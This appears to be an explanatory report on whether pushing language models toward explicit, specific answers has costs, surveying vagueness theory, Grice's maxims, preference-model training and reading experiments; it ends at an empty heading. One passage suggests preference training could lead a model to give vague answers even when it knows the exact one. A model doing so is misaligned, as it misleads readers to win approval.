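# Precision and helpfulness in language models: whether pushing for explicit answers has a cost

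## What explicit, specific and vague mean, and what the studies measure

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build assistants on these models can change how the assistants answer by training the model on examples, rewriting its drafts, or adding an instruction that asks for specifics. One common aim is explicitness, which means stating more of the intended meaning and leaving less for the reader to work out. Explicit answers are easier to check and harder to misread, but they may also read stiffly, run long or include details the model had no grounds for, and readers may like them less than looser ones. These drawbacks are hard to measure, partly because "explicit" refers to several largely unrelated changes, and partly because studies differ in what they count as a worse answer.

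One example illustrates most of the distinctions. A meeting ended at 11:47 a.m., at the same moment as another meeting down the hall. Someone asks, "When did the meeting end?" All five answers below are true.

| Answer | How fine it is | Borderline cases? | What the hearer must already know | Speaker's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "11:47" | To the minute | No | Which meeting; morning or night | Full |
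| "About a quarter to twelve" | Within some minutes | Yes | The same | Full |
| "Late morning" | Within an hour or so | Yes | Which meeting | Full |
| "Probably 11:47" | To the minute | No | The same as for "11:47" | Weakened |
| "When the other one did" | Depends on the hearer | No | Which other meeting, and when it ended | Full |

An answer can change in one column without changing in another. "Probably 11:47" is as fine-grained as "11:47" but less committed. "When the other one did" gives the exact time to a hearer who knows when the other meeting ended, but is nearly useless to anyone else.

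### Five changes under one name

When most people ask for a precise answer, they probably want finer detail. This report calls that specificity, meaning how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. Granularity is an answer's level on the scale from coarse to fine, where "late morning" is coarse and "11:47" is fine. Detail has a drawback unrelated to style: the more specific a claim, the less likely it is to be true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. In symbols, P(11:47) ≤ P(between 11:40 and 11:50) ≤ P(between 11:00 and noon), because each claim entails the next. Someone with a hazy memory of the morning might give these probabilities of 30%, 80% and 99%. Abstention, which means declining to answer, is beyond the coarse end of the scale because it cannot be false but doesn't help.

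A second change gives the text a single reading. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, collected 2,123 English sentences and paired each with a more specified version. In one of them, "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope", the telescope may be Andrei's instrument or something in the bag. Removing a second reading often makes a text longer, but here changing "with" to "through" leaves only the first reading without adding any words.

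The third change makes a sentence understandable without its context. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines this exactly. If s is a sentence and c is the sentences before it, a rewrite s′ is valid if a reader can interpret s′ without context and s′ on its own is true in exactly the same circumstances as s in c. The paper's example is a Wikipedia sentence about Croatia's football team that begins "Their best result thus far". The rewrite replaces "Their" with "The Croatia national football team's" and inserts "in the FIFA World Cup". This lengthens the sentence from 16 words to 25, and a reader who had the paragraph learns nothing new from the extra words.

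In the training data that Choi and colleagues gathered from Wikipedia, 60% of sentences needed such rewriting to stand alone, 31% already stood alone, and annotators judged that small edits could not fix the other 9%. Annotators disagreed about how much background an unfamiliar reader needs. In a pilot study, news and fiction were harder to rewrite this way than encyclopedia text.

The definition deliberately doesn't require a rewrite to preserve implications. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the reply that their best result was reaching a final implies "no", but a valid rewrite can omit that implication. A rewrite can also stand alone without adding finer detail. "The product meeting ended when the budget meeting ended" needs much less context than "when the other one did", but it still doesn't give a clock time.

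The fourth change is stating confidence, by adding "probably", "I'm certain" or "80% sure". The fifth is using a fixed format, such as a form whose end-time field accepts only hours and minutes. A fixed format can also cause the other changes. For example, a person who knows only that the meeting ended before lunch must leave that field blank or make up a time.

### Vagueness and the things people confuse with it

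In the strict sense, a word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "About a quarter to twelve" clearly covers 11:47 and clearly excludes 10:30. Knowing the exact time doesn't settle whether it covers 11:38, because the doubt is over what "about" means. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, represent this with an open parameter. "The game starts at noon" is true if the game starts at exactly 12:00, while "The game starts noonish" is true if it starts within t minutes of 12:00, where the language doesn't fix the value of t. Replacing 12:00 with 11:45 in the second case gives the meaning of "about a quarter to twelve".

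They also distinguish between vague words and vague uses of words. A model that answers "noon" on one run and "12:00" on the next varies its wording, but neither expression is vague.

An answer can be general, or coarse, without being vague. "Between 11:30 and noon" covers half an hour but has exact limits, whereas "late morning" is both coarse and vague because its limits are unclear. Experimenters have not always separated the two. In *The utility of vagueness*, Green and van Deemter point to a study whose "vague" condition added plus or minus 3% to a number. This gives an exact range with no borderline cases, so findings of this kind are about coarse answers rather than vague ones. Researchers disagree about whether borderline cases themselves ever help a reader, or only the other features that tend to accompany them.

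Ambiguity means having two or more distinct readings, like "bat" the animal and "bat" the club. Specialists don't fully agree on how it relates to vagueness. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the readings are very close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates the two because an ambiguous word definitely has each of its meanings, while the sharpened versions of a vague word are only acceptable ways of making it more exact. For judging answers, the more useful difference is what a speaker needs to fix each one. She can clear up an ambiguity by choosing the reading she had in mind, but to replace "about a quarter to twelve" with something exact, she needs a fact about the time that she may not have.

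Underspecification is the broadest of these notions. A text is underspecified when it leaves out something the reader needs to know what the writer means. Wildenburg and colleagues adopt an account in which every ambiguous sentence is underspecified, but some underspecified sentences are not ambiguous. For example, "Don't spend too much" has one reading but leaves open whether the hearer should save money or time. If two other meetings took place that morning, "when the other one did" is both underspecified and ambiguous, because "the other one" could mean either meeting.

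What counts as missing information depends on what the reader is doing. The encyclopedia's entry on ambiguity gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which doesn't specify whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. A customer would be annoyed to get it raw at a restaurant but not at a butcher's. Similarly, "11:47" doesn't specify morning or night, but hardly anyone at an office would notice.

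Uncertainty is a property of the speaker, not the words, so an uncertain speaker can still give a precise answer. Égré's example is "two or four or six", which reveals uncertainty but is perfectly precise, since it is clear which numbers would make it true. A speaker can also know the exact answer and give a vague one, as when someone who watched the clock answers "late morning".

### Hedging

A hedge indicates how confident the speaker is in a claim without changing the claim. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, compare "Jane left the party" with "Jane left the party, I think". The speaker puts forward the same proposition in both but takes less responsibility for it in the second. Some hedges indicate a weak attitude ("I believe", "I suspect"), and others indicate weak evidence ("apparently", "reportedly", "perhaps").

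Suppose the meeting actually ended at 11:49. "About a quarter to twelve" is still true. "Probably 11:47" gives a false time, though it signals that the speaker is unsure. The two answers can feel equally cautious, but a study that counts both as "hedged" will mix changes in what is claimed with changes in how committed the speaker is to the claim. Some linguists also use "hedge" for words like "about", which make the claim less precise. This report uses it only for words like "probably", which weaken the speaker's commitment.

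Whether "probably" is a hedge depends on the question. "Jane probably left" is a hedged claim about Jane when it answers "Who left the party?", but when it answers "Who probably left the party?" it is a plain claim about a probability, and Benton and van Elswyk do not count it as a hedge. The meeting question is about a time, not a probability, so "probably 11:47" is a hedged answer.

### Grice's maxims

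The standard account of how much a speaker ought to say comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the idea that conversation is a joint undertaking in which people expect each contribution to suit the purpose at hand. He sorts the more particular expectations, which he calls maxims, under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
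- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

The maxims can conflict, and the conflict between quantity and quality matters most for specific answers. In Grice's example, two people are planning a trip through France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know that this is less than the one who asked needs. The one who asked assumes that the other is still cooperating, and infers that the other does not know the town and could not be more exact without going beyond the evidence.

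The same reasoning applies to the meeting. A colleague who left early and saw the room empty before lunch has evidence for "late morning" but not for "11:47". If the questioner is filling in a timesheet, the colleague can't give the minute that quantity requires without violating quality. "Late morning" satisfies quality, and the questioner can infer that the colleague doesn't know the exact time. If the colleague does know it, the same answer is true but misleading, because the questioner will draw the same inference. A colleague with a fair guess could compromise with "probably 11:47".

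It is less clear that saying too much is a fault. Grice calls the second half of the quantity maxim disputable, since extra information might merely waste time. But he adds that it can raise side issues, and that hearers may look for a point in it that isn't there. He also describes a speaker who is asked whether something is true and volunteers that it is certain, then lists the evidence. The hearer may begin to wonder whether the matter is controversial. "It ended at 11:47, that is definite, I checked the calendar and the door log" is more explicit than "11:47" in almost every way, but could well be less reassuring.

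Within the maxim of Manner, avoiding ambiguity can conflict with brevity, because the wording that rules out a second reading is often longer. Grice doesn't say how to weigh the maxims against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* reports that some critics find them too loosely worked out to explain many of the inferences people draw, while others would derive them all from more general principles such as relevance. The maxims are more useful for identifying a trade-off than for predicting how readers will settle it.

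### How choices become a training signal

In practice, developers decide which answers are better largely by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they pick. They use many thousands of these picks to train a second model, the preference model, to predict people's choices. Usually, the preference model gives each answer a single score r, and the predicted chance that people choose answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded picks as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the preference model, now called a reward model, scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Some methods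 skip the separate model and train the language model directly on the pairs, and some use another language model instead of people to choose between answers.

Nothing in this procedure refers to precision. If the people comparing "11:47" with "late morning" tend to prefer one, for good reasons or bad, the scores will reflect that preference and training will extend it to questions that nobody compared. Some preference models favour vague answers over specific ones.

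### What counts as a worse answer

Studies of explicitness measure five main outcomes. Fluency is how natural the text reads, and researchers measure it with human ratings or an automatic substitute, such as how predictable the wording is to another model. The automatic score can drop because of an unusual number that no reader would find awkward. Length is easy to count, but its effect is hard to separate from that of specificity, since more specific answers tend to be longer and a reader who rejects one may object only to its length. Correctness depends on the grading rule. If the reference answer is 11:47, "late morning" may earn full, partial or no credit. Task success is whether the person could do what they wanted with the answer. Preference is which answer people choose, and studies usually report it as a win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that one answer wins.

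Preference is the outcome that training uses most directly, but the answer people prefer can be the less helpful one. The person choosing often doesn't know the truth, and to someone who was not at the meeting, a wrong "11:52" looks as good as the correct "11:47". People also usually choose before anyone uses the answer, so a mistake that would surface an hour later doesn't affect the choice. And they may have no purpose of their own, only an instruction to pick the better text, whereas how much detail helps depends on the purpose. Grice compares information to money, since people often give it without knowing what the recipient will do with it. "Late morning" is enough for someone wondering whether colleagues are free for lunch, but useless to the person with the timesheet. A confident but wrong "11:52" would serve that person even worse, though it might well be the preferred answer.

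## Theory: when a vague message can serve a listener better than an exact one

A colleague who doesn't know exactly when a meeting ended does well to answer "late morning". It is harder to show that the phrase's unclear limits help, since "between 11:00 and noon" is about as safe and has exact limits. Economists and linguists have looked for situations in which a vague message is better than every exact one, mostly using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Van Deemter's *Utility and Language Generation* (2009) separates the question of why human languages contain vague words from the question of when a particular speaker should choose one. The second question matters more for judging answers, but the best-known result came from work on the first.

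### Lipman's argument

The economist Barton Lipman wrote the first version of his paper in 1999 and left its argument almost unchanged. Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, imagines a speaker who sees a fact, such as a man's height, and picks one word from a fixed stock. The listener hears the word without seeing the height, and then acts. The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. Speaker and listener want the same thing, so every outcome is equally good for both.
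2. The speaker knows the height, or at least has a definite belief about it.
3. No word costs more to say or to understand than another.
4. The listener knows the speaker's rule for matching words to heights.
5. A word means nothing beyond the way the speaker uses it.

Lipman considers a speaker who has only a few words for endlessly many heights, because a speaker with a separate word for each height would just give the exact height.

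Suppose the speaker always calls a man "tall" if he is 180 cm or more and "short" if he is less. Each word then picks out a definite set of heights, so Lipman counts the language as precise. He counts it as vague if the speaker randomises, calling a man of 178 cm "tall" on some days and "short" on others. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and it roughly describes how people waver over borderline cases.

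The proof starts with the pair of strategies, one for each person, that earns the highest possible average payoff, V*. Suppose the speaker's strategy is a coin flip between two fixed rules, A and B. Then V* = ½V(A) + ½V(B), where V(A) and V(B) are what each rule earns against the listener's strategy. Neither can exceed V*, because V* is the maximum, so both must equal it. The speaker could therefore follow A every time and lose nothing. Rule A and the listener's strategy also form an equilibrium, meaning that neither person could gain by changing strategy alone. So vagueness can do as well as precision but no better, and Lipman expects it to do strictly worse except in unusual cases.

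In his example, a listener has to pick up a stranger, Mr. X, at an airport. The listener can see who is taller than whom but can't measure anyone, and gets one guess. The best two-word language uses one word for heights above the population's median and the other for heights below it. The listener guesses the tallest person after hearing the first word and the shortest after hearing the second. With two other people waiting and heights spread evenly over their range, the guess is right 58% of the time, against 33% with no message. If the speaker instead chooses the word by coin flip whenever Mr. X's height is in the middle half of the range, the guess is right 52% of the time.

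The winning language here is very coarse, since "tall" covers half the population. Lipman's result favours sharp limits but gives no reason to prefer fine detail, so it doesn't support the case for more specific answers.

Lipman takes the result as a sign that standard models leave something out, not that people should stop saying "tall". His entire abstract is "I don't know". He argues that uncertainty, the obvious candidate for what is missing, is not enough on its own. If the speaker only glimpsed Mr. X, the height in the model can be reinterpreted as her blurry impression of his height. The proof still holds, and the best language sorts her impressions, or the beliefs they lead to, into sharply separated groups.

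### Conveying the shape of a belief

*On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2021) starts from an uncertain speaker, as Frazee and Beaver's *Vagueness is Rational Under Uncertainty* had done. Someone who was at a party has to say how many people came. She is sure it was between 40 and 100, and thinks 70 is the most likely figure. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but doesn't convey that she favours 70. "Between 60 and 80" is more informative but may exclude the truth. "I'm 80% confident that it was between 60 and 80" is accurate but clumsy. "Around 70" leaves room for 55 or 85 while conveying that numbers near 70 are more likely.

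In their model, "around n" means "within y of n", where the language leaves y open. The listener starts with some idea of how likely each number is and how widely people use "around", and keeps every combination that would make the sentence true. In symbols,

P(number is k, given "around n") ∝ P(number is k) × P(y is at least |n − k|),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Numbers close to n gain because they fit both narrow and wide uses of the word, whereas distant ones fit only the wide uses.

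Suppose that 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 people attended a talk, and a listener considers these numbers equally likely. A speaker then says "around 20", which could equally well mean within 0, 5 or 10 of 20. An attendance of 20 fits all three meanings, 15 and 25 fit two each, and 10 and 30 fit one each. That makes nine equally likely combinations, so the listener's probabilities for 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 become 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9.

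| Attendance | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's belief | 5% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Listener after "around 20" | 11% | 22% | 33% | 22% | 11% |
| Listener after "between 10 and 30" | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Listener after "between 15 and 25" | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

To compare the messages, Égré and colleagues use Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the listener's belief ends up from the speaker's. If both people later learn the true attendance, each will be more surprised the less likely they had thought it. The divergence is how much more surprised the speaker should expect the listener to be than herself. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible attendance numbers, where p is the speaker's probability for each number and q is the listener's. A divergence of zero means that the listener has recovered the speaker's belief exactly.

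For "around 20", p/q is 2.1 for 20 and 0.45 for each of the other four numbers, which have a combined probability of 0.30. The divergence is 0.30 × ln 0.45 + 0.70 × ln 2.1 = −0.24 + 0.52 = 0.28. For "between 10 and 30", it is 0.10 × ln 0.25 + 0.20 × ln 0.5 + 0.70 × ln 3.5 = −0.14 − 0.14 + 0.88 = 0.60. For "between 15 and 25", it is infinite, because the listener has ruled out two numbers that the speaker thinks possible.

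The infinite penalty, the model's version of Grice's maxim of quality, is harsh. Real listeners probably allow some slack and wouldn't be infinitely surprised to learn that 30 people came. But even if the listener reserves a 5% probability for each excluded number, the divergence for "between 15 and 25" is 0.37, still worse than for "around 20". Égré and colleagues work through a larger case, with numbers from 0 to 8 and a belief peaked at 4, and get a divergence of 0.65 for "around 4" and 0.89 for the best exact interval.

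The advantage of a vague message depends heavily on what the speaker believes. In the next table, the listener stays the same and only the speaker's belief changes. The exact message is the best one of the form "between i and j", where i and j can be the same number.

| Speaker's belief about 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | Divergence for "around 20" | Divergence for the best exact message |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 70%, 10%, 5% | 0.28 | 0.60 ("between 10 and 30") |
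| 20% each | 0.09 | 0 ("between 10 and 30") |
| 0%, 10%, 80%, 10%, 0% | 0.54 | 0.46 ("between 15 and 25") |
| Certain that it was 20 | 1.10 | 0 ("20") |

So a speaker's uncertainty alone doesn't make a vague message better. "Around" works best when the speaker thinks one value is clearly the most likely but can't rule out many others. A speaker who doesn't think any value stands out does better with an interval, and one who knows the answer should give it.

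Some of the model's conclusions hold whatever the listener believed beforehand. "Around n" raises the odds of numbers nearer n relative to more distant ones, whereas "between i and j" leaves the relative odds of numbers inside the interval unchanged. The shift towards nearer numbers is larger if the listener considers why the speaker said "around". She could have given an interval, so her choice suggests that she thinks one number is the most likely.

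### Whether the two results conflict

Égré and Spector argue that their account doesn't conflict with Lipman's, because the two define vagueness differently. Lipman modelled vague uses of words, while they model words that are themselves vague. By Lipman's definition, a speaker who says "around 20" every time she holds the belief in the first table is using precise language, because she follows a fixed rule, even though "around" has no exact limits.

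Lipman's definition also counts precise words as vague if a speaker alternates between them, for example by calling squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half. Égré and Spector conclude that a model of vagueness needs words that have their own meanings before speakers use them.

In a postscript to his paper, Lipman agrees that his approach doesn't separate vague words from vague uses of words, but he questions whether a word has any meaning apart from its use. If it has none, there is nothing to separate. His more damaging objection is that Égré and Spector compare "around 20" with exact numbers and intervals, when the speaker could also state her probabilities: "70% for 20, 10% each for 15 and 25, 5% each for 10 and 30". That message has a divergence of zero. If saying and understanding it took no effort, Lipman's theorem would apply again, and "around" could at best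 do equally well. Égré and Spector concede that there would be no case for vague words if such alternatives were available, and that a full account has to include the effort longer messages take.

"Around 20" can serve a listener better than any exact number or interval because it conveys a rough probability distribution in two words. This benefit comes partly from brevity, so a writer has less need of the vague phrase when there is room for a longer answer and the reader can follow percentages.

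### Cost, context and uses nobody foresaw

Once the effort of producing or understanding a message counts, a vague message can easily be better than an exact one, but the advantage may not come from its vagueness. Lanius (2021), in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, reviews nine proposed benefits of vagueness and rejects them all, usually because some other property of the vague word explains the benefit. He compares "324,542 people" with "many" and "more than 1,000". Both alternatives drop detail that a listener may not need, though only "many" is vague. "Many" is also shorter and avoids numbers, which could make it easier to process whether or not it has borderline cases. Experimenters have had trouble separating these properties.

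Lanius adds that any saved effort is lost when a borderline case comes up, because the listener must then work out what the speaker meant. Lipman points out that adding a penalty for complexity to existing models makes speakers use fewer words, but each word still has sharp boundaries. He suspects that people start with a vague view of the world, and he knows of no model that captures this. For now, the argument that vagueness saves effort supports short, coarse answers better than vague ones.

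Lipman argues that a word can depend on context without being vague. "Tall" could have an exact limit that changes with the context, such as 15 inches for a newborn and 6 foot 10 for a professional basketball player. His result then holds within each context, as long as both people know which one they are in. Dependence on context therefore favours vagueness only if they don't know, or if remembering so many limits is harder than remembering one vague meaning. The second idea is plausible, but Lipman notes that nobody has modelled it.

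The listener may also lack the background to use an exact figure. Égré and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Frank Veltman, in which a runner is asked how fast he can run the steeplechase. "11 minutes 12 seconds" is exact, but a listener who knows nothing about steeplechase times learns more from "very fast". The "around" model doesn't explain this case, because the runner knows his time. The assumption that understanding takes no effort fails here, because the listener would have to look up other runners' times to make sense of the figure. Adding "which is very fast" to the figure would solve the problem but make the answer longer.

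Sometimes the speaker doesn't know what situations the message will have to cover. Lipman points to contracts that require someone to take "appropriate care" or act "with all due speed". An exact deadline could turn out absurd in circumstances neither side imagined, so the parties leave the standard open and trust that its meaning will be clear enough when the time comes. He calls this a possible direction for a theory, since no plausible model of unforeseen circumstances can yet handle such contracts.

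### Searching when people classify things differently

Lipman assumes that the listener knows exactly how the speaker uses each word. Van Deemter, in *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, drops this assumption, arguing that people inevitably draw the line for words like "tall" and "blue" in different places. In his story, one of the Emperor's 1,000 eunuchs has stolen a diamond, and a dying witness can say only that the thief is tall.

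Suppose the Emperor takes "tall" to mean taller than average, which covers about 500 men. If the thief is among them, the guards will search an average of 250 men before finding the diamond. But if the witness had a looser standard and the thief is below average height, they will search all 500 without finding it and then about 250 of the rest, or 750 in total. With no description, they would search an average of 500.

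Now suppose the Emperor recognises borderline cases. He counts 100 men as definitely tall, 400 as doubtful and 500 as definitely not tall, and the thief is equally likely to be in either of the first two groups. If the guards start with the 100, the expected search is ½ × 50 + ½ × (100 + 200) = 175 men. Searching the same 500 in random order takes 250 on average. Ranking everyone by height and starting with the tallest shortens the expected search further, provided the witness was more likely to call taller men "tall".

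Lanius objects that the time saved comes from ranking, which doesn't require borderline cases. A word could have a sharp limit at 170 cm and still let the guards line the men up by height. Van Deemter anticipates a similar objection and answers that a listener who allows for other people's limits is already treating the word as vague. The disagreement is partly about what to call vagueness, but Lanius seems right that ranking saves the time.

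The argument is mainly advice to listeners, since it shows that the Emperor should not treat "tall" as a sharp category. It doesn't establish that the witness should have preferred "tall" to "185 cm", and van Deemter allows that the figure might have been more helpful, although people would naturally take it as approximate.

### When interests differ

Every argument so far relies on the speaker and listener wanting the same thing. In *Intentional Vagueness*, Blume and Board (2008) examine what happens when they don't. They use "vague" in yet another sense, to describe language in which the same message can leave listeners with different impressions.

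The model fits a contractor who knows whether a repair job is small (t = 0) or large (t = 1). She describes the job with a message m between 0 and 1, and the client's impression is m plus a random error. The client then sets a budget a. He wants the budget to match the job, so his payoff is −(t − a)². She wants it to be higher than that by b, so her payoff is −(t + b − a)². The larger b is, the more their interests conflict.

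A contractor with a large job sends 1, the strongest message available, whenever her messages carry any information. With a small job, the clearest message is 0, and she sends it if b is low enough. With a higher b, she may shade her description towards "large". In one of Blume and Board's examples, b is 0.5, three-quarters of jobs are large, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and she sends 0.26 for a small job. This vagueness is intentional, because she could have been clearer. In equilibria that return to balance after a small disturbance, more conflict produces more intentional vagueness.

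This benefits the speaker at the listener's expense, but the random error can also help both of them. Suppose b is 0.6 and three-quarters of jobs are large. In an error-free language, a contractor who says the job is small gets a budget of 0, and one who says it is large gets 1. She wants 0.6 for a small job, and 1 is closer to that than 0, so she always says the job is large. The client learns nothing and sets 0.75 every time, which is more than she wanted for a small job. With error, he never fully trusts his impression and adjusts the budget less in response to it, so she can give him some information without her budget dropping to 0.

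This works only when the conflict is strong enough to prevent exact communication but not so strong that even a noisy language conveys nothing, which in this example happens when b is above 0.75. Lipman accepts results of this kind but points out that they can't explain why friends with a common goal speak vaguely.

### Testable predictions

If these theories are right, exactness should have the greatest downside when the speaker is unsure, the detail doesn't matter to the listener, or the two have different interests.

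An instruction to be exact should therefore help on questions that the speaker can answer and hurt on those she can't. In the attendance example, saying "20" instead of "around 20" removes a divergence of 1.10 if she knows the number, but gives her a 30% chance of being wrong if she holds the belief in the first table. A study that averages over both kinds of question could find no effect because two large effects cancel out. The same reasoning suggests letting a language model give coarser answers when it is unsure, as some researchers have tried. To show that borderline cases help, though, an experiment has to compare "around 20" with an exact interval of similar width, because comparing it with "20" only tests whether coarse answers help.

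Researchers can test relevance by keeping the facts fixed and changing what the reader needs them for. For example, knowing to the minute when a meeting ended should help someone filling in a timesheet, but only add reading time for someone deciding when to go to lunch. If readers dislike the exact answer equally in both situations, they probably object to its style or length.

When speakers and listeners have different interests, speakers should choose vaguer wording than listeners would want. Blume and Board don't discuss language models, but training on people's choices between answers could create a similar gap, because it rewards a model when its answer is chosen, while the reader needs the answer to be right. If people are less likely to reject a vague answer than an exact one that might be wrong, training would favour the vague answer even when the model knows the exact one.

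## Experiments with people who read exact and vague wording

Theorists who defend vague wording often argue that a listener may find a word like "many" easier to process than a number like "45". Green and van Deemter tested this in *Vagueness as Cost Reduction* by giving students and staff at the University of Aberdeen the same instruction in vague or exact words and measuring how quickly and correctly they followed it. Participants looked at squares filled with dots on a laptop screen and pressed a key to choose the square that the instruction described. The experiments did not measure which wording people liked.

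### Choosing between squares of dots

In the first experiment, 25 people chose between two squares with fewer than ten dots each. The instructions were either vague, such as "Choose the square with many dots", or exact, such as "Choose the square with seven dots". Overall, the wording made no reliable difference, probably because two opposite effects cancelled out. When one of the squares had four dots or fewer, people did better with the exact number, since they can recognise such small quantities without counting. When both squares had more than four dots, people responded faster to the vague instruction, but only if it described the square with more dots.

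The second experiment, with 20 people, left out the small quantities. One square always had 25 dots, and the other had anywhere from 5 to 45. People read the instruction before the squares appeared, so reading time didn't count. They took an average of 0.93 seconds to choose after a vague instruction and 1.25 seconds after an exact one, with error rates of 4.5% and 9.3%. The advantage of vague wording shrank as the difference between the squares grew, and disappeared when they differed by 20 dots. Green and van Deemter suspect that with such a large gap, people who read "45 dots" stopped estimating and just looked for the fuller square.

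This is weaker evidence for vagueness than it seems, because the vague instructions also differed from the exact ones in other ways. They contained no numbers, and they allowed an easier method, since finding the square with "many" dots only requires seeing which is fuller. They arguably weren't vague in use either, because with two squares on the screen, "many" could only mean the fuller one, so there were no borderline cases.

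A third experiment, with 30 people, separated vagueness from the use of numbers. Each screen now had three squares, for example with 16, 25 and 34 dots, and there were four kinds of instruction:

| | Exact | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| With a number | "the square with 16 dots" | "a square with about 20 dots" |
| Without a number | "the square with the fewest dots" | "a square with few dots" |

The middle square was the borderline case. "About 20" fits 16 dots best, but 25 is only one dot further from 20, and the meaning of "about" doesn't clearly exclude it.

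People took an average of 1.9 seconds when the instruction had no number and 3.8 seconds when it had one. Vagueness made no reliable difference to speed, with or without numbers. For example, people followed "the fewest", which is exact, about as quickly as "few", which is vague.

People also chose the middle square more often when the instructions used numbers, on 30% of trials against 3%. That choice is a mistake after "the square with 16 dots" but only a poorer match after "a square with about 20 dots", so the vague instructions have no clear error rate to compare. Vague wording doubled the share of middle-square choices from 11% to 22%, as one would expect if people interpreted "about" literally.

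In a fourth experiment, Green and van Deemter gave 38 participants instructions that all contained a number. Some instructions required matching a quantity ("6 dots", or vaguely "about 10 dots"), and others required only a comparison ("fewer than 20 dots", or vaguely "far fewer than 20 dots"). People were faster when they only had to compare. Vagueness again had no overall effect, although people followed "far fewer than 20" slightly faster than "fewer than 20", probably because it narrowed down the choice more. When the squares have 6, 15 and 24 dots, "fewer than 20" fits two of them and "far fewer than 20" arguably fits one.

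Green and van Deemter conclude that vague expressions can help readers, but that the help may come from features that accompany vagueness, such as avoiding numbers and permitting comparison. Any benefit from borderline cases themselves has been hard to find. The experiments don't rule one out, because the groups were small and failing to find a difference doesn't show that two wordings are equal. But if borderline cases saved readers anything close to the two seconds that numbers added, the third experiment would probably have detected it.

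Green and van Deemter offer a rule for programs that turn data into text, such as weather forecasts. The program should give the number when it is below five. Above five, wording without numbers is easier to follow, whether it is vague or exact, especially when the alternatives are close together. A language model might therefore make its answers more exact without slowing the reader by using exact wording that has no numbers. For example, "the cheapest plan" is exact enough for someone choosing a plan, but not for someone budgeting for it.

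### Round numbers

Often the answer is just a number, and a writer can make it easier for the reader only by rounding it. To study when people round, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber asked strangers in Paris and Lille for the time in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*. The experimenters didn't look at the strangers' watches, so they had to use the answers alone to estimate how many people rounded. Exact answers would be multiples of five minutes 20% of the time, so if m is the percentage of answers that are multiples of five, the share of people who round is (m − 20) / 80. Among people with digital watches, for example, m was 65.8, so about 57% rounded.

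| Who answered, and what they knew | Share who rounded |
|---|---|
| Students with analogue watches | 97% |
| Students with digital watches | 57% |
| Shoppers asked only for the time | 94% |
| Shoppers told that the asker's watch was wrong | 49% |
| Walkers, when the asker's appointment was 16 to 30 minutes away | 97% |
| Walkers, when the appointment was less than 15 minutes away | 75% |

Laziness explains some of the rounding, since reading an analogue watch to the minute takes effort. It doesn't explain why more than half of the students with digital watches rounded, when they could have read out the display. They may have rounded out of habit, but habit can't explain the shoppers' answers. The shoppers all wore analogue watches, and the share who rounded fell by 45 percentage points when the asker held up a watch that needed setting. The walkers had a weaker cue, since the asker mentioned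 only the time of an appointment, but they still gave more exact answers when it was close enough for a minute or two to matter.

Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that speakers care more about being useful than about being strictly truthful. At 3:08, "It's 3:10" is false and a strict grader would mark it wrong, but someone with an appointment at 3:30 loses nothing by it.

These experiments measured what speakers chose to say, so they show what speakers thought would be useful, not what listeners wanted. *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions* (Gibbs and Bryant, 2008) reports four more experiments on how people answer when asked for the time, and they have the same limitation. Van der Henst and colleagues assumed that round times are easier for the listener.

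Solt, Cummins and Palmović (2017), in *The Preference for Approximation*, tested that assumption. In their first experiment, 34 German speakers saw a list of train departure times, then a single time, and had to say whether it had been in the list. With lists of three, they were right 88% of the time for quarter-hours such as 3:15, 85% for other multiples of five such as 3:10, and 79% for times such as 3:21. The difference disappeared with lists of five, which came last, perhaps because people had developed strategies by then. Round times also have fewer syllables on average, and syllable counts explained the results as well as roundness did.

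A second experiment, in which 22 people checked sums such as 3:45 plus 30 minutes, made brevity a less likely explanation. When the starting time and the number of minutes added were both in quarter-hours, people were right 97% of the time and took 0.8 seconds. When neither was a multiple of five minutes, they were right 83% of the time and took 1.4 seconds. Quarter-hours were also easier than other multiples of five, which suggests that people calculate more easily with the main divisions of the clock.

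So round times are easier to remember and use, at least in short tasks. But the participants had to treat every time as exact, including 3:15, so the experiments tested round expressions rather than approximate meanings, as Solt and colleagues acknowledge. The results are a reason to say "11:45" instead of "11:47" when two minutes don't matter, but not to add "about", except to warn the listener that the time is rounded.

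### How coarse an answer people want

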